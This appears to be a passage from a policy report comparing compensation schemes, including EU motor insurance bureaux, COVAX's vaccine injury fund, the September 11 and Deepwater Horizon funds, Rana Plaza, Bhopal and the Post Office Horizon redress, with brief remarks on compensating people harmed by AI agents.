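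After paying the cyclist, the German bureau bills the Polish insurer for the €40,000, its own expenses and a handling fee. The insurer has two months to pay. If it doesn't, the Polish bureau must pay within one more month. The cyclist isn't involved in this process and may never learn the insurer's name.

The cyclist does not face the Hamburg patient's problems with evidence and enforcement abroad. He needs only a number plate to start his claim. In most of Europe he does not need to know whether the van was insured, because the bureaux no longer ask for a card. They assume that a vehicle is insured in the country where it is normally based, as the Council of Bureaux's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Internal Regulations* (2020) describes. Even if the van's owner had stopped paying his premiums, the Polish bureau would have to reimburse the German one.

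The same guarantee protects the cyclist if the Polish insurer goes bankrupt. The Polish bureau pays, so in practice the surviving Polish insurers bear the cost. That can be a heavy burden. In Romania, the motor insurance market leader, City Insurance, lost its licence in 2021, and the next market leader, Euroins, lost its licence in 2023.

Insurers also sell policies across borders, so two drivers from the same town may depend on a company in another country. Since the end of 2023, EU law has required every member state to have a body that pays victims when such an insurer becomes insolvent. That body then recovers the money from its counterpart in the insurer's home country.

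People injured by a car while visiting another EU country can claim at home through a separate route. Every motor insurer in the EU must appoint a claims representative in each of the other member states, so a Dane hit by a Spanish car in Seville can go home and negotiate in Danish. If she has no reasoned answer after three months, she can turn to a Danish compensation body, which pays her and recovers the cost from Spain. Spanish law usually still determines how much she gets.

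### Hit and run

The bureaux can bill each other only if the vehicle's origin is known. When it is unknown, or when a local driver has no insurance, the victim claims from a national guarantee fund.

Suppose a driver hits a pedestrian in Cork and drives off. The pedestrian reports it to the police and claims against the Motor Insurers' Bureau of Ireland, to which every motor insurer in the country must belong. If nobody can trace the driver, the bureau pays what the driver would have owed her. She still has to show that the driver was careless, because Irish law generally bases road accident claims on fault and the bureau only takes the driver's place. A guarantee fund of this kind gives victims someone to claim against when the defendant is missing, but unlike a no-fault fund, it still requires them to prove fault.

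If the driver is known but uninsured, the bureau pays in the same way and can then try to recover the money from the driver. Uninsured drivers rarely have much money, so most of the cost falls on people who buy insurance. The Irish bureau received 1,927 claims over uninsured and untraced vehicles in 2023, up from 1,740 in 2022, and estimated that these claims added about €35 to every motor premium (The Irish Times, 2024). In Britain, claims against uninsured drivers fell from about 25,000 a year in 2004 to around 11,000 before rising again, according to Insurance Post's *Uninsured driver claims rise for first time in over a decade*.

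Hit-and-run claims are easy to invent, because a driver who has reversed into a wall can blame an unidentified vehicle and there is no other driver to deny it. EU law therefore lets guarantee funds refuse claims for property damage caused by unidentified vehicles. If the fund has paid somebody for significant injuries from the same accident, it must also pay for the property damage, though it may deduct up to €500. So if the pedestrian in Cork has only bruises and a broken laptop, the fund may refuse to pay for the laptop. A fund may also refuse to compensate passengers if it proves that they knew the car was uninsured when they got in.

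These exclusions prevent many small frauds but not large ones, since a serious injury still allows a large claim. Insurance Post's *Motor Insurers’ Bureau (MIB)* reports on a British motorcyclist who sought £4 million under the agreement for untraced drivers but whose own posts gave a different account. The case was apparently the largest finding of dishonesty under that agreement.

If a vehicle has no number plate, or one that belongs to another vehicle, EU law also treats it as based in the country where the accident happened. The local guarantee fund then pays the victim and can't reclaim the money from the country shown on the plate. Without this rule, two funds could each refuse to pay while they argued over where the car was from.

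### Vaccine injuries in 92 countries

COVAX was an international programme that bought and distributed COVID-19 vaccines, mainly to countries that could not easily buy their own. Manufacturers would not sell unless governments promised to cover the cost of any lawsuits over side effects. A few large court awards could have been ruinous for a country with a small health budget.

In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, manufacturers passed vaccines to WHO before they reached the countries that used them, so that WHO's legal immunity shielded the manufacturers. WHO was then supposed to arrange for injured people to settle their claims. This approach lost credibility after UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, because the UN relied on its immunity in court and set up no other way for victims to claim. Attaran and Wilson (2015) argued in *The Ebola Vaccine, Iatrogenic Injuries, and Legal Liability*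 for an international no-fault fund for emergency vaccines in low-income countries.

COVAX created a no-fault compensation program for vaccine injuries. The University of Oxford's *COVAX (WHO) Covid Vaccine NFCS* says a levy on each dose paid for it, while WHO's *COVAX No-Fault Compensation Program* says donors did. Both can be true, since donors were paying for the doses. WHO's launch statement, reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *COVAX* (2021), called the levy small. The program also had $150 million of insurance, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *$150 million made available for COVID-19 vaccine adverse event compensation scheme*. That is less than nine cents for each of the 1.75 billion doses COVAX delivered.

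Suppose a teacher in Malawi still has weak legs after a COVAX dose. The programme covers only permanent impairment and death, so she could not claim for a temporary illness. She waits at least 30 days after the injection, finds a registered health professional who will support her claim that the vaccine caused the injury, and applies online for free. ESIS, an American claims-handling company, checks that her vaccine is on the programme's list and that the dose came through COVAX. It can also send investigators to collect information locally.

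A panel of nurses then decides whether the vaccine was the most probable cause. If the nurses refuse her claim, she can appeal to a second panel that includes physicians, also appointed by ESIS. WHO says a court would demand more proof, but "most probable cause" is not far from the ordinary civil test of more likely than not. Her main advantage is that she does not have to prove fault or pay for a lawsuit.

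ESIS belongs to Chubb, the insurance group that helped arrange the programme's insurance, so the group could have a financial interest in claims being refused. The approval figures show no sign that this influenced decisions, but there are too few to rule it out.

The award is the average annual income per person (GDP per capita) in the claimant's country, multiplied by 12 and by a harm factor for the severity of the injury:

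award = GDP per capita × 12 × harm factor.

FDAnews' *WHO Compensation Program for COVID-19 Vaccine Side Effects Launched* gives examples using 2019 GDP per capita, which was $2,099.60 in India and $411.55 in Malawi. The full scale based on those figures is below.

| Permanent impairment | Harm factor | Award in India | Award in Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 0.1 | $2,520 | $494 |
| 10% to below 25% | 0.25 | $6,299 | $1,235 |
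| 25% to below 50% | 0.5 | $12,598 | $2,469 |
| 50% to below 75%, or death | 1.0 | $25,195 | $4,939 |
| 75% or more | 1.5 | $37,793 | $7,408 |

The programme adds $100 for each day in hospital, up to 60 days, at the same rate in every country. If doctors put the teacher's impairment at 30% and she spent 20 days in hospital, she would receive $2,469 for the impairment and $2,000 for the hospital stay, or $4,469 in total. In Malawi, the maximum hospital benefit of $6,000 is more than the award for a death. Other schemes have also differed on whether awards should depend on national income.

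Before the claimant gets the money, she signs a release. It states that the payment admits no fault, and once she signs it she can no longer go to court, as the law firm Burness Paull explains. Until then, she can sue instead.

### Why did so few people claim?

By 31 May 2024 the programme had received 172 claims or enquiries, or about one for every ten million doses. ESIS could identify the vaccine as COVAX's in only 23 of them. Chu, Chang and Ho's *Comparative analysis of fourteen COVID-19 vaccine injury compensation systems* reports that 16 of the 23 had won compensation. By comparison, South Korea's national scheme had received 97,699 applications by December 2023.

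The University of Oxford's *NFCS KPI Summary* (2024) notes that the programme does not publish how much it has paid. Sixteen awards at the typical Indian figure would total about $400,000. Even if the true sum is several times larger, it is a tiny fraction of the $150 million of insurance.

A low number of serious injuries does not by itself explain why COVAX made so few awards. The British scheme pays only for disability of at least 60%, a much stricter threshold than COVAX's, yet by July 2024 it had approved 181 claims in a country that had given more than 150 million doses. The same rate would have produced up to about 2,000 awards from COVAX, more than a hundred times the actual number. British patients were older on average and received a different mix of vaccines, which could explain a difference of several times but not one this large.

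COVAX's low claim rate partly reflects a general reluctance to claim. In Britain, people reported between 2,000 and 5,000 suspected side effects per million doses of most COVID-19 vaccines, but made only 21 compensation claims per million doses. Most of those side effects were presumably too mild to be worth claiming for. But Britain's claim rate was still more than 200 times COVAX's.

Low awareness probably explains much of the rest. COVAX left it to each national government to tell people about the programme, and nobody has established what those governments told them. The experience of a parallel scheme is not encouraging. The African Union's vaccine trust had its own no-fault fund, which also covered several Caribbean states, and it had received no applications at all by February 2024. Gyurko, Uberti and Macleod (2026), in *Covid-19 Vaccine NFCS*, describe what happened in Jamaica, which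 joined that fund in June 2021. At the end of August a newspaper quoted the health minister as saying that Jamaicans could get compensation for vaccine injuries. A week later, another quoted him as saying that the country had no such programme. (A federation of drug manufacturers paid for the Oxford research, although its findings are hardly flattering to the schemes that protect its members.)

The forms were also an obstacle, because claimants needed medical evidence and doctors were often unwilling to blame a new vaccine. Gyurko and her colleagues heard from people in New Zealand who could not find a doctor to file their claim, even though the country has a familiar accident compensation system and plenty of doctors. Finding one would probably have been harder in rural Malawi.

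A new scheme can still attract many claims. Estonia's started only in May 2022, yet it drew more claims per dose than any other scheme in the Oxford study. The government ran a publicity campaign, and claimants could sign in to the national health portal, which already held their records, and press a button to claim. Because Estonia did both, the comparison can't separate the effect of publicity from that of easy filing.

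Many of those who found COVAX's programme then had trouble with its narrow coverage, which excluded doses that a government had bought directly or received as a gift from another country. Two people in the same city could receive the same manufacturer's vaccine, and only one of them could claim. Of the 172 claims and enquiries, 149 were not identified as involving a COVAX dose, and some of these lacked enough information to tell. A vaccination card might show the brand and batch, but few patients would know who had paid for the shipment.

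The time limits were also awkward. According to GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*, a dose counted only if the patient received it within two years of the vaccine's first release in any country. If a manufacturer first shipped a vaccine in Europe in December 2020, cover ended in December 2022, even in places where the first doses had arrived a year later. Applications close permanently on 30 June 2027.

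The nurses' review of claims seems to have been the smallest obstacle. They approved 70% of eligible claims, the second-highest rate among the 14 schemes that Chu and colleagues compared, after Japan's 74%. That rate is uncertain because it rests on only 23 cases, and people who got that far probably had strong claims. Still, a more generous standard of proof would have helped very few people, because so few claims reached review.

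The programme still helped persuade manufacturers to supply the vaccines and governments to accept them, which was a large part of its purpose. But a fund can do that well and leave most injured people uncompensated, so the number of countries covered is a poor measure of whether victims are getting money.

### What each scheme needs

The motor system depends on two legal duties, to insure a vehicle and to display a plate. Most vehicles therefore have an insurer that can pay for the harm they cause, and any bystander can use the plate to find out who it is. Neither duty works perfectly. Britain has required motor insurance since the 1930s, but the Motor Insurers' Bureau estimates that people still drive about 300,000 uninsured cars there every day. Police seized almost 160,000 uninsured cars in 2025, according to CILT(UK)'s *Record number of uninsured cars seized in the UK* (2026). Guarantee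 funds can afford to cover the gap because insured drivers far outnumber uninsured ones.

The system also needs bureaux to trust each other to pay. They have good reason to, since each bureau is sometimes owed money and sometimes owes it. If a bureau stopped reimbursing its neighbours, they would soon stop accepting its members' insurance, and lorry drivers from its country would have to buy cover at every border.

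COVAX supplied a short list of products through a single programme to a fixed set of countries. It could therefore charge for each dose in advance and write the terms of compensation into the supply arrangements, without compulsory insurance or cooperation between national insurers. Its weakness was that patients mostly did not know which doses were covered, although the programme and its suppliers did. In a road accident, by contrast, the number plate is in public view.

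The two schemes also differ when nobody can trace the source of the harm. A pedestrian hit by an untraced car can claim from a guarantee fund, but a patient whose dose couldn't be traced to COVAX could claim only if they lived in a country with its own scheme.

Most AI agents carry nothing like a licence plate. The moderators of DSEwiki, the German developers' wiki, could see what the agents there wrote but not who they belonged to. A list like COVAX's would be easier to draw up, at least for models that a known company sells to known customers, but it would miss copies that people download and run themselves. A driver from a country without a participating bureau has to buy motor insurance at the border before going any further, but an agent that enters a clinic's computer from abroad passes no such checkpoint.

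## How were awards set, and why were some schemes accepted and others resisted?

COVAX fixed its awards in advance, using a formula that awarded about five times as much for a death in India as for one in Malawi. Many schemes set awards after a disaster, when claimants can compare their awards with other people's. Nearly every bereaved family joined a fund for the September 11 attacks, although many disliked its terms. The settlement for the Bhopal gas leak paid more than half a million people, and survivors were still contesting it in court 34 years later.

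### The September 11th fund

The US Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund eleven days after the attacks of 2001, largely to protect the airlines. The same law limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage. Families could sue for a share of that insurance money or claim from the taxpayer-funded scheme, which had no cap. Anyone who filed a claim gave up the right to sue for damages, except against the terrorists.

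The attorney general put one lawyer in charge, Kenneth Feinberg, who had mediated other mass claims. He wrote the rules with the Justice Department and decided the awards, and claimants could not appeal the amount in court. Before the rules became final, he and his staff met families, employers and victims' groups, and considered 2,687 comments on a published draft.

Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, in *Final Report* (2004), calculated an award for a death by starting with the victim's recent income and subtracting tax and the share that the victim would have spent on themselves. They projected the rest to the end of an average working life, with normal pay rises and a 3% reduction for the risk of unemployment, and converted the total to its present value. The fund used men's average working life for everyone because it is longer than women's. The standard calculation ignored income above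 $231,000 a year, though families could ask for more.

The fund added to this $250,000 for the victim's suffering and $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependant. A widow with two children therefore started at $550,000, whatever her husband had earned. The fund then deducted life insurance, pensions and similar payments, which reduced its total bill by 29%, or $2.9 billion. The averages below are calculated from the fund's own totals after those deductions.

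| Victim's yearly income | Families paid | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | $0.8 million |
| Under $25,000 | 163 | $1.1 million |
| $25,000 to $99,999 | 1,591 | $1.5 million |
| $100,000 to $199,999 | 633 | $2.3 million |
| $200,000 to $999,999 | 399 | $3.7 million |
| $1 million or more | 77 | $5.9 million |

People in the top group had earned at least 40 times as much as those earning under $25,000, but their families received only about five times as much. Awards for a death ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million, with a median of $1.68 million. The fund paid $7.05 billion for 2,880 deaths and 2,680 injuries, and 97% of the bereaved families took part.

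The fund put much of its effort into talking to people. Staff told families roughly what they could expect before they committed themselves, and anyone could ask for a hearing without cross-examination. The fund held 3,962 hearings, 931 of them before Feinberg. Administration still cost only 1.2% of the money awarded, partly because Feinberg's firm worked for free. More than a thousand lawyers also represented families free of charge.

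A participation rate of 97% may overstate families' approval, because the alternative was a slow lawsuit for a share of limited insurance money. Families also hesitated to file. *Choosing Cash or the Courthouse* (Craig, 2008) reports that nearly half the claims arrived in the last month of a two-year filing period. Some families sued over the rules, including the treatment of high earners, and lost in 2003.

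*Perceptions of Procedural and Distributive Justice in the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund* (Bornstein and Poser, 2007) reports that 71 claimants were reasonably satisfied with how the staff had treated them, but less satisfied with the unequal awards and the deductions. The fund deducted life insurance payouts, so a family with life insurance received less from it than an otherwise similar family without.

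Feinberg came to share the objection to unequal awards. A firefighter's widow would ask him, "Why am I receiving less money than the stockbroker's widow?" He had no answer that satisfied her. In his final report, he suggested that a future fund should pay every family the same amount. This would avoid guessing what victims would have earned, save time and cause less resentment. He added that if the equal sum is modest, such as $250,000, families should keep the right to sue, a condition people often leave out when they cite him.

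The law professor Anthony Sebok argued in *The Post-September 11 Compensation of Different Victim Groups* (2004) that equal payments would probably have made the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund much less successful. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, explained why in 2008. Congress wanted to keep people out of court, so it had to offer the banker more than the waiter. He said the result was "very, very divisive".

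The fund's figures suggest that both were right. Dividing the same money equally would have given each family about $2.08 million. Most families of people who earned under $100,000 would have gained. For the 476 families of people who earned $200,000 or more, the average award would have fallen by almost half from about $4 million, and these families had the strongest reason to sue and the most money to do it with. Equal payment is easier when a fund does not need to persuade people not to sue. After the 2007 shootings at Virginia Tech, Feinberg distributed private donations and paid the same amount for every death. *Compensating the Victims of Catastrophe* points out that both programmes still published their rules and offered claimants a hearing.

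No formula could satisfy the people whom Congress had left out. In *Unconventional Responses to Unique Catastrophes*, Feinberg (2014) recalls letters from parents who asked why they were not eligible when their children had died in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing or the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center.

### The Gulf Coast Claims Facility

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. American law already required BP, which was drilling the well, to pay for the damage. After a meeting with President Obama in June, BP put up $20 billion and agreed that Feinberg should handle the claims. The president promised people on the Gulf coast that BP would not control the fund.

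The Gulf Coast Claims Facility opened in August 2010, and by late that year it was offering claimants three choices. They could take a quick payment, $5,000 for an individual or $25,000 for a business, with almost no further evidence. They could submit full records and receive a final offer. Under either of these options, they had to give up the right to sue BP and the other companies involved. The third choice was to claim for losses so far and keep that right, which meant more paperwork and waiting. A shrimper with a boat loan to repay might well take the $5,000, even if he expected to lose far more.

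Feinberg told claimants he was independent, although BP had hired him and was paying his firm $850,000 a month. Claimants' lawyers asked the federal court in New Orleans to intervene. In February 2011 Judge Carl Barbier accepted that BP might have left decisions on individual claims to Feinberg, but found that neither Feinberg nor the facility was fully independent of BP. The judge ordered them to stop calling themselves neutral and to tell claimants they could consult a lawyer.

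The ruling mattered most to people without lawyers. If a shrimper believes that a neutral official is telling him to accept an offer, he has less reason to ask anyone else. Feinberg had wide discretion in both schemes, as the families of September 11 victims knew, but the US Treasury did not benefit from low awards the way BP did.

The facility paid over $6.2 billion to more than 220,000 claimants, according to Insurance Journal (2012). Many of them complained that similar claims got different results. Stephen Teague, a lawyer at a nonprofit firm in Mississippi, described "a lot of inequitable treatment of claims" in Facing South's *Audit finds BP disaster fund underpaid $64M for losses* (2012). The Department of Justice had ordered the audit after hearing such complaints. The department chose BDO Consulting as the auditor after it and the attorneys general of the five Gulf states interviewed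 candidates.

BDO examined tens of thousands of files and then searched more than a million claims for the same mistakes. As a result, about 7,300 claimants received an extra $64 million, or nearly $9,000 each on average. That is about 1% of the money paid, a respectable error rate for a fund that had to start work within weeks. The facility let people who had received too much keep the money. Such an audit is more useful for finding departures from a fund's rules than for judging whether the rules were fair, and many of the complaints were about the rules.

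In 2012 BP and the claimants' lawyers agreed on a settlement, and a programme supervised by Judge Barbier replaced the facility. BP soon complained that the new administrator was paying businesses for losses the spill had not caused, but the courts held BP to the agreement. This gave claimants better evidence of the programme's independence than anything the earlier facility could offer.

### Rana Plaza

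The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, held several factories that made clothes for foreign brands. It collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Bangladesh had no national insurance scheme for injuries at work, and the factory owners could not have paid for losses on this scale.

Survivors and relatives sued retailers in Delaware and Ontario but lost. Judges in both places held that the retailers had owed no duty to another company's workers. Both courts also applied Bangladesh's short time limit, which barred many of the claims. The Ontario court used Bangladeshi law because the injuries had happened in Bangladesh. The same place-of-damage rule would help the patient in Hamburg.

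The compensation scheme came out of negotiation. In September 2013 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour, hosted a meeting in Geneva called by a global trade union. Rana Plaza Arrangement's *The Arrangement* lists Bangladeshi unions, several brands, campaign groups and the Bangladeshi government as present. The participants agreed to calculate payments from an ILO treaty, the Employment Injury Benefits Convention of 1964 (Convention 121). No brand had to admit liability, and the scheme did not examine who was to blame.

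Awards under the Rana Plaza Arrangement depended on the worker's wage and age, the number of dependants and, for survivors, the severity of the injury. They covered lost income and medical care. The organisers said they were replacing specific losses, not trying to make poor families better off, as the Arrangement's *How were claims calculated?* explains.

Convention 121 sets a minimum benefit of half the worker's earnings for a widow with two children. If a sewing-machine operator earned $70 a month, his widow would receive $35 a month. Over 25 years that comes to

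$35 × 12 × 25 = $10,500,

before any reduction for paying it all at once. The real scheme needed $30 million for about 2,850 claims, which is also about $10,500 each, though this covers injuries as well as deaths. The average September 11 award for a death was roughly 200 times as much.

The money came from donations to a trust fund that the ILO set up in January 2014. Most of it came from clothing brands, with a significant contribution from the Bangladeshi prime minister's relief fund, according to Rana Plaza Arrangement's *The Rana Plaza Donors Trust Fund*. Brands had no legal duty to donate, so each had a reason to wait for the others. The Italian company Benetton, whose clothes rescuers had found in the rubble, gave $1.1 million only in April 2015, after a long public campaign.

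Because of this delay, families had received only 70% of their awards by the second anniversary of the collapse, according to UN News' *UN-backed fund reaches $30 million target to compensate victims of Bangladesh factory* (2015). The remaining 30% followed in July 2015. Survivors, particularly those who could not return to factory work, complained about the wait and about how little the money covered.

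Still, the scheme avoided a long legal fight like the one that followed Bhopal. Unions and campaigners had helped to design it, and the formula came from a treaty that predated the disaster, so neither side could easily accuse the other of choosing a formula to suit itself. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour rights groups, describes how organisers used the same approach, again relying on voluntary donations, for two 2012 factory fires, at Tazreen in Bangladesh and Ali Enterprises in Pakistan.

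### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal. The plant belonged to an Indian company that was 50.9% owned by Union Carbide, an American corporation. In February 1985 India's parliament gave the central government the exclusive right to represent every victim, including the power to settle their claims.

There were good reasons for this. Most victims were poor, and American lawyers had flown in to sign up clients by the thousand. But the government had its own interests, because state-owned institutions held shares in the Indian company and officials had licensed and inspected the plant.

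India sued Union Carbide in New York, arguing that its own courts could not handle the case. In 1986 a federal judge dismissed the suit because the witnesses and evidence were mostly in India. The government then sued in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion. In February 1989, while the Supreme Court of India was hearing a dispute over interim payments, the two sides settled everything for $470 million, about 14% of the amount claimed. The Court's later judgment, *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2023), says they did so "possibly with a little nudge from the Court".

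The court defended the settlement by arguing that thousands of destitute people needed money quickly. It also worried about enforcement. Union Carbide's assets in India were worth only about 1 billion rupees (around $65 million), so India would have had to collect any larger judgment in the United States. An American court might have refused to enforce that judgment because Indian law made the company liable without any of the usual defences.

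The judges estimated compensation at 50,000 to 200,000 rupees for a permanent disability and 25,000 to 100,000 for a temporary one. At the exchange rate of the time, 200,000 rupees was about $13,000. They assumed 3,000 deaths, 20,000 temporary disabilities and 50,000 minor injuries. Officials later counted 5,295 deaths, 35,455 temporary disabilities and 527,894 minor injuries, though fewer permanent disabilities than the judges had expected. Divided among the roughly 105,000 people in the court's estimate, $470 million would have been about $4,500 each. By 2022 the official number of victims was about 573,000, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*. Divided among that many people, the same sum is about $820 each.

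The fund had a surplus because it earned interest and the rupee fell against the dollar. Most of the injured received 25,000 rupees in the 1990s, worth less than $1,000, and about the same again after the Supreme Court ordered the government in 2004 to distribute the surplus. Survivors' groups argue that awards were low because officials wrongly classed many lasting illnesses as temporary or minor.

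Money was only part of the dispute. The victims had not chosen their representative, and nobody asked them about the deal before the court approved it. The settlement also ended the criminal cases, until the court restored them in 1991. In the same ruling, the court upheld the payment but told the government to make up any shortfall. It also told the government to buy medical insurance for at least 100,000 people who might fall ill later, including children not yet born, but the government never did.

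For years the government opposed victims' attempts to reopen the Bhopal settlement, but in 2010 it asked the court to make Union Carbide pay more than $1 billion extra. The court refused in March 2023. It held that it could set a settlement aside for fraud but could not simply increase the amount, and it called the government's failure to buy insurance "gross negligence". The judges added that reopening the case could force each victim to prove their injury from the beginning. The Leaflet's *Bhopal gas tragedy* reports that survivors' groups condemned the decision as a "judicial assault" on their rights.

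The ruling is hard to fault legally, but it held half a million people to a bargain that a government had made for them and then failed to carry out in full. In the UN Compensation Commission, Iraq, the payer, had little say over individual claims, whereas in Bhopal the victims had little say and no other way to seek compensation. A government that settles on its citizens' behalf could avoid much of this by publishing the proposed terms, hearing objections and letting people opt out, as judges usually require in American class actions. It could also agree in advance that the payment will rise if the number of victims is much higher than expected.

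### Should the same injury earn the same award everywhere?

Suppose an AI tool that calculates drug doses makes the same error in three countries. In each, a 35-year-old loses 40% of their ability to work for the remaining 30 years of their career. The three people earn $50,000, $8,000 and $2,000 a year. Ignoring pay rises and interest, each person loses 0.4 × 30 = 12 years' earnings.

A fund has $720,000 for the three claimants, which equals their combined losses. It could base awards on local earnings, pay everyone the same amount, or pay each person $60,000 plus 75% of their lost earnings.

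| Rule | Earns $50,000 | Earns $8,000 | Earns $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local earnings | $600,000 | $96,000 | $24,000 |
| One global sum | $240,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Floor with a supplement | $510,000 | $132,000 | $78,000 |

The scheme would also cover the actual cost of medical care, because an imported artificial limb is no cheaper for a patient in a poor country.

The case for basing awards on local earnings is that each person gets back what they lost. Prices are also lower in poorer countries, so $24,000 buys more there than in richer ones. The Rana Plaza scheme used each worker's own wage. COVAX used national averages, so a banker and a farmer in the same country would receive the same amount.

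But under this rule, injuring poor people costs the developer less. If the dosing tool harmed 1,000 people, the developer would owe $600 million in the richest of the three countries and $24 million in the poorest. A $100 million safeguard would pay for itself in the first country but not in the second, so a company that cares only about minimizing its costs might test risky products where wages are low. Earnings are also a poor measure of how much a person suffers, and of the work of someone who cares for children at home.

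Paying every victim the same global sum treats the injury as equally serious everywhere. The UNCC did this with its $2,500 departure awards, and it works well for small amounts. At $240,000, the lowest earner would receive 120 years' pay, which would encourage false claims in any scheme with a low standard of proof. The highest earner would get less than five years' pay and would probably go to court instead, if the fund allowed it. The global sum would also be much smaller if most victims lived in poor countries and the fund had only enough to cover all victims' actual earnings losses. With eight victims in the poorest country and one in each of the others, it would fall to $88,800.

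A floor with a supplement is less precise than awards based on local earnings and less equal than uniform awards. In the example, the highest award is 6.5 times the lowest, compared with 25 times under local earnings. The September 11th fund used a similar design within one country. It also covered 249 people who were foreign citizens or lived abroad. Most of them lived in the United States, so a dishwasher's parents in Mexico could receive an award based on American wages.

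The floor seems the best of the three for serious injuries, mainly because it gives the poorest victims a meaningful sum without driving the richest away. Its level is a political choice, though, and countries whose companies pay will want it lower than countries whose citizens claim. A fund could separately ease the problem of injuries costing companies less in some countries, by charging the company the same amount for each injury wherever it happens and spending any surplus on medical care.

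### What claimants want besides money

The best evidence comes from the September 11th fund. For *Framing the Choice Between Cash and the Courthouse*, Hadfield (2008) surveyed and interviewed more than 150 injured people and relatives of the dead about choosing between the fund and a lawsuit. Those who chose the fund mostly wanted to avoid the distress of litigation, and many valued speed and an end to the matter. But more than half said the decision was difficult. They worried about unfair payments, about nobody being held accountable for the deaths, and about taking what felt like hush money.

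Many of them also blamed people other than the terrorists. Only a quarter thought the terrorists bore more than half of the responsibility, and others named airport security firms, intelligence agencies and the president. Joining the fund meant giving up the chance to question those people under oath. Hadfield reached only ten of the roughly 100 people who sued, too few for statistical analysis, but they spoke of wanting facts, accountability and change. Her overall sample was also small compared with the thousands of claimants, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply.

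A hearing seems to matter even when it does not change the result. Lind and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 1990) interviewed 286 people who had been through injury lawsuits in American courts. People whose cases had gone to trial or arbitration thought the process was fairer than did those whose lawyers had settled privately. Their views depended little on how much they had won or how long the case had taken, and more on whether it had been treated carefully and with dignity. The fund's hearings gave families some of this care and dignity by letting them talk about the person who had died as well as about earnings. A fund with a million small claims could not hold a hearing for everyone, but it could explain each decision and offer a hearing after a death or serious injury.

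An apology can also make victims more willing to accept an offer, but one that expresses only sympathy may make them less willing. In *Apologies and Legal Settlement*, Jennifer Robbennolt (2003) asked 145 people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and offered to cover their costs. Without an apology, 52% were inclined to accept, compared with 73% when the cyclist apologised and took responsibility, and 35% when the cyclist expressed only sympathy. The injuries were imaginary and the sums modest, so the exact percentages would not carry over to a disaster. Still, companies that fear lawsuits tend to express only sympathy, and a scheme like Rana Plaza's, in which nobody admits liability, makes an apology that takes responsibility less likely.

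Hadfield therefore wanted to change what claimants had to give up. *Choice Between Cash and the Courthouse* (Silsby, 2008) reports that she recommended either letting people take the money and still sue, or giving them a simpler forum with some of a court's powers to investigate. Companies will be less willing to pay into a fund that leaves them open to lawsuits, so the simpler forum may be easier to negotiate. It would also suit people harmed by an AI agent, who usually cannot find out what happened without the developer's logs.

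## What happened when governments and companies compensated people for software and data harms?

For years, thousands of British postmasters were in much the same position as someone harmed by an AI agent, because the other side held the records that would have explained their losses. Between 1999 and 2002, the Post Office gave its branches an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. Bugs sometimes made Horizon show losses that had never happened. The Post Office insisted the data was right, made postmasters cover the supposed losses, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

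In both Horizon and Australia's Robodebt debt collection programme, an institution trusted a computer's output over the people it accused, and then had to compensate thousands of them. Neither system used AI as people now understand it, and Robodebt relied on simple averaging.

### The Post Office and its four schemes

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that the Horizon software had led to many hundreds of wrongful convictions and that the Post Office had wrongly held many thousands of people liable for losses. In 2019 the Post Office settled a lawsuit with 555 postmasters, and a series of compensation schemes followed. The amounts below come from the business department's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

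| Scheme | For whom | Opened | Optional fixed award | Paid by 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | People held liable for false losses, but neither convicted nor part of the lawsuit | May 2020 | £75,000 | £1,026 million, plus £17 million on appeal |
| Overturned Convictions | People whose convictions the courts had quashed | July 2021 | £600,000 | £68 million |
| Group Litigation Order | The 492 people in the lawsuit who had no conviction | March 2023 | £75,000 | £235 million |
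| Horizon Convictions Redress | People whose convictions Parliament quashed by law | July 2024 | £600,000 | £319 million |

Each scheme responded to the latest group the government could no longer ignore. The inquiry concluded that a single scheme, had it been properly considered in 2020 or 2021, would have been the best way to pay people promptly. It also found that running the first three schemes separately caused very substantial delays. By the time postmasters' lawyers proposed merging the schemes in 2022, starting again would have delayed payment even more.

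The Post Office had also expected only a few hundred people to claim when it opened the shortfall scheme for six months, according to the National Audit Office's *Government’s compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026), but more than 2,400 did. Others applied after the deadline and waited over two years to learn whether their claims would count, because the Post Office and the department had not agreed who would fund them. In January 2025, 314 of the claims from 2020 were still unresolved.

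Compensation for postmasters worked fairly well for small claims but badly for large ones. Reviewers relaxed the evidence requirements because the Post Office had often deprived postmasters of important records, and people who claimed less than £20,000 usually got what they asked for. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry accepted evidence that the Post Office and its lawyers had been too adversarial in their opening offers, some of which rose by more than £100,000 after the claimant refused. By mid-October 2025, no independent person had yet begun the job of overseeing offers in the shortfall scheme and pushing the two sides to settle.

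Many postmasters also objected to asking the Post Office for money at all. The National Audit Office examined seven British compensation schemes, and only the one for infected blood was independent of the body responsible for the harm. The Post Office inquiry recommended a permanent public body to design and run future schemes. But the inquiry left the Post Office in charge of checking fixed-award claims, because only the Post Office had the information to confirm that a branch had suffered a shortfall.

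### What the fixed awards bought

People who chose the fixed award did not need to have their losses valued, and the process was much faster. In the group litigation scheme, once the department had a complete claim, a fixed award took an average of 24 working days and a full assessment took 147. The averages from registration to final payment were 224 and 521 working days, so on both routes gathering the information took longer than deciding the claim.

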